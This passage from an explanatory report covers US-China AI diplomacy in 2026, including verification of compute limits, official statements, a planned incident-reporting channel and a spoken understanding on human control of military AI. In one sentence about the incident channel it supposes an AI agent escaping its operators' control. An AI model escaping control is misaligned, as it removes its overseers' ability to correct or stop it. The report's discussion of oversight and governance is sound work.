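No country has installed such equipment for an AI agreement, so the danger is still hypothetical. An agreement could reduce it by requiring operators to delete stored data after a few weeks, but inspectors would then have less time to check a suspicious record.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

Official talks have dealt with accidents and military decisions but have produced no limit on compute. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would begin a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). A research centre at Fudan University (2026) wrote that the long-term prospects for AI cooperation "remain promising". Asia Times (2026) reports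 that some other Chinese commentators were less trusting and thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

On 14 September Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about the calls by Amodei and others to slow frontier AI, and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's framing, not a position on any particular way of slowing down. China has therefore neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown that both sides could verify. Amodei had combined his plan with proposals to block chip sales to China and prevent the theft of models, so Beijing had reason to suspect that the plan was meant to preserve the American lead. A democracy that trailed the United States in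 AI might have replied in much the same way.

Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical, but the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

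Even an incident channel requires some openness. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A warning that an AI agent had escaped could also reveal the agent's capabilities to a rival.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls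 for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Those words do not mention military decisions. With no written text and no published means of checking compliance, outsiders cannot tell whether the two presidents agreed to the same thing. The promise would also be much harder to verify than a cap on compute, because an army could change its software as soon as inspectors left.

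China, a one-party state, has spoken more warmly of international rules in these talks than the United States, a democracy. That may reflect their positions in the race, since the leader usually loses more from limits. Neither has yet offered to let the other's inspectors into a data centre.
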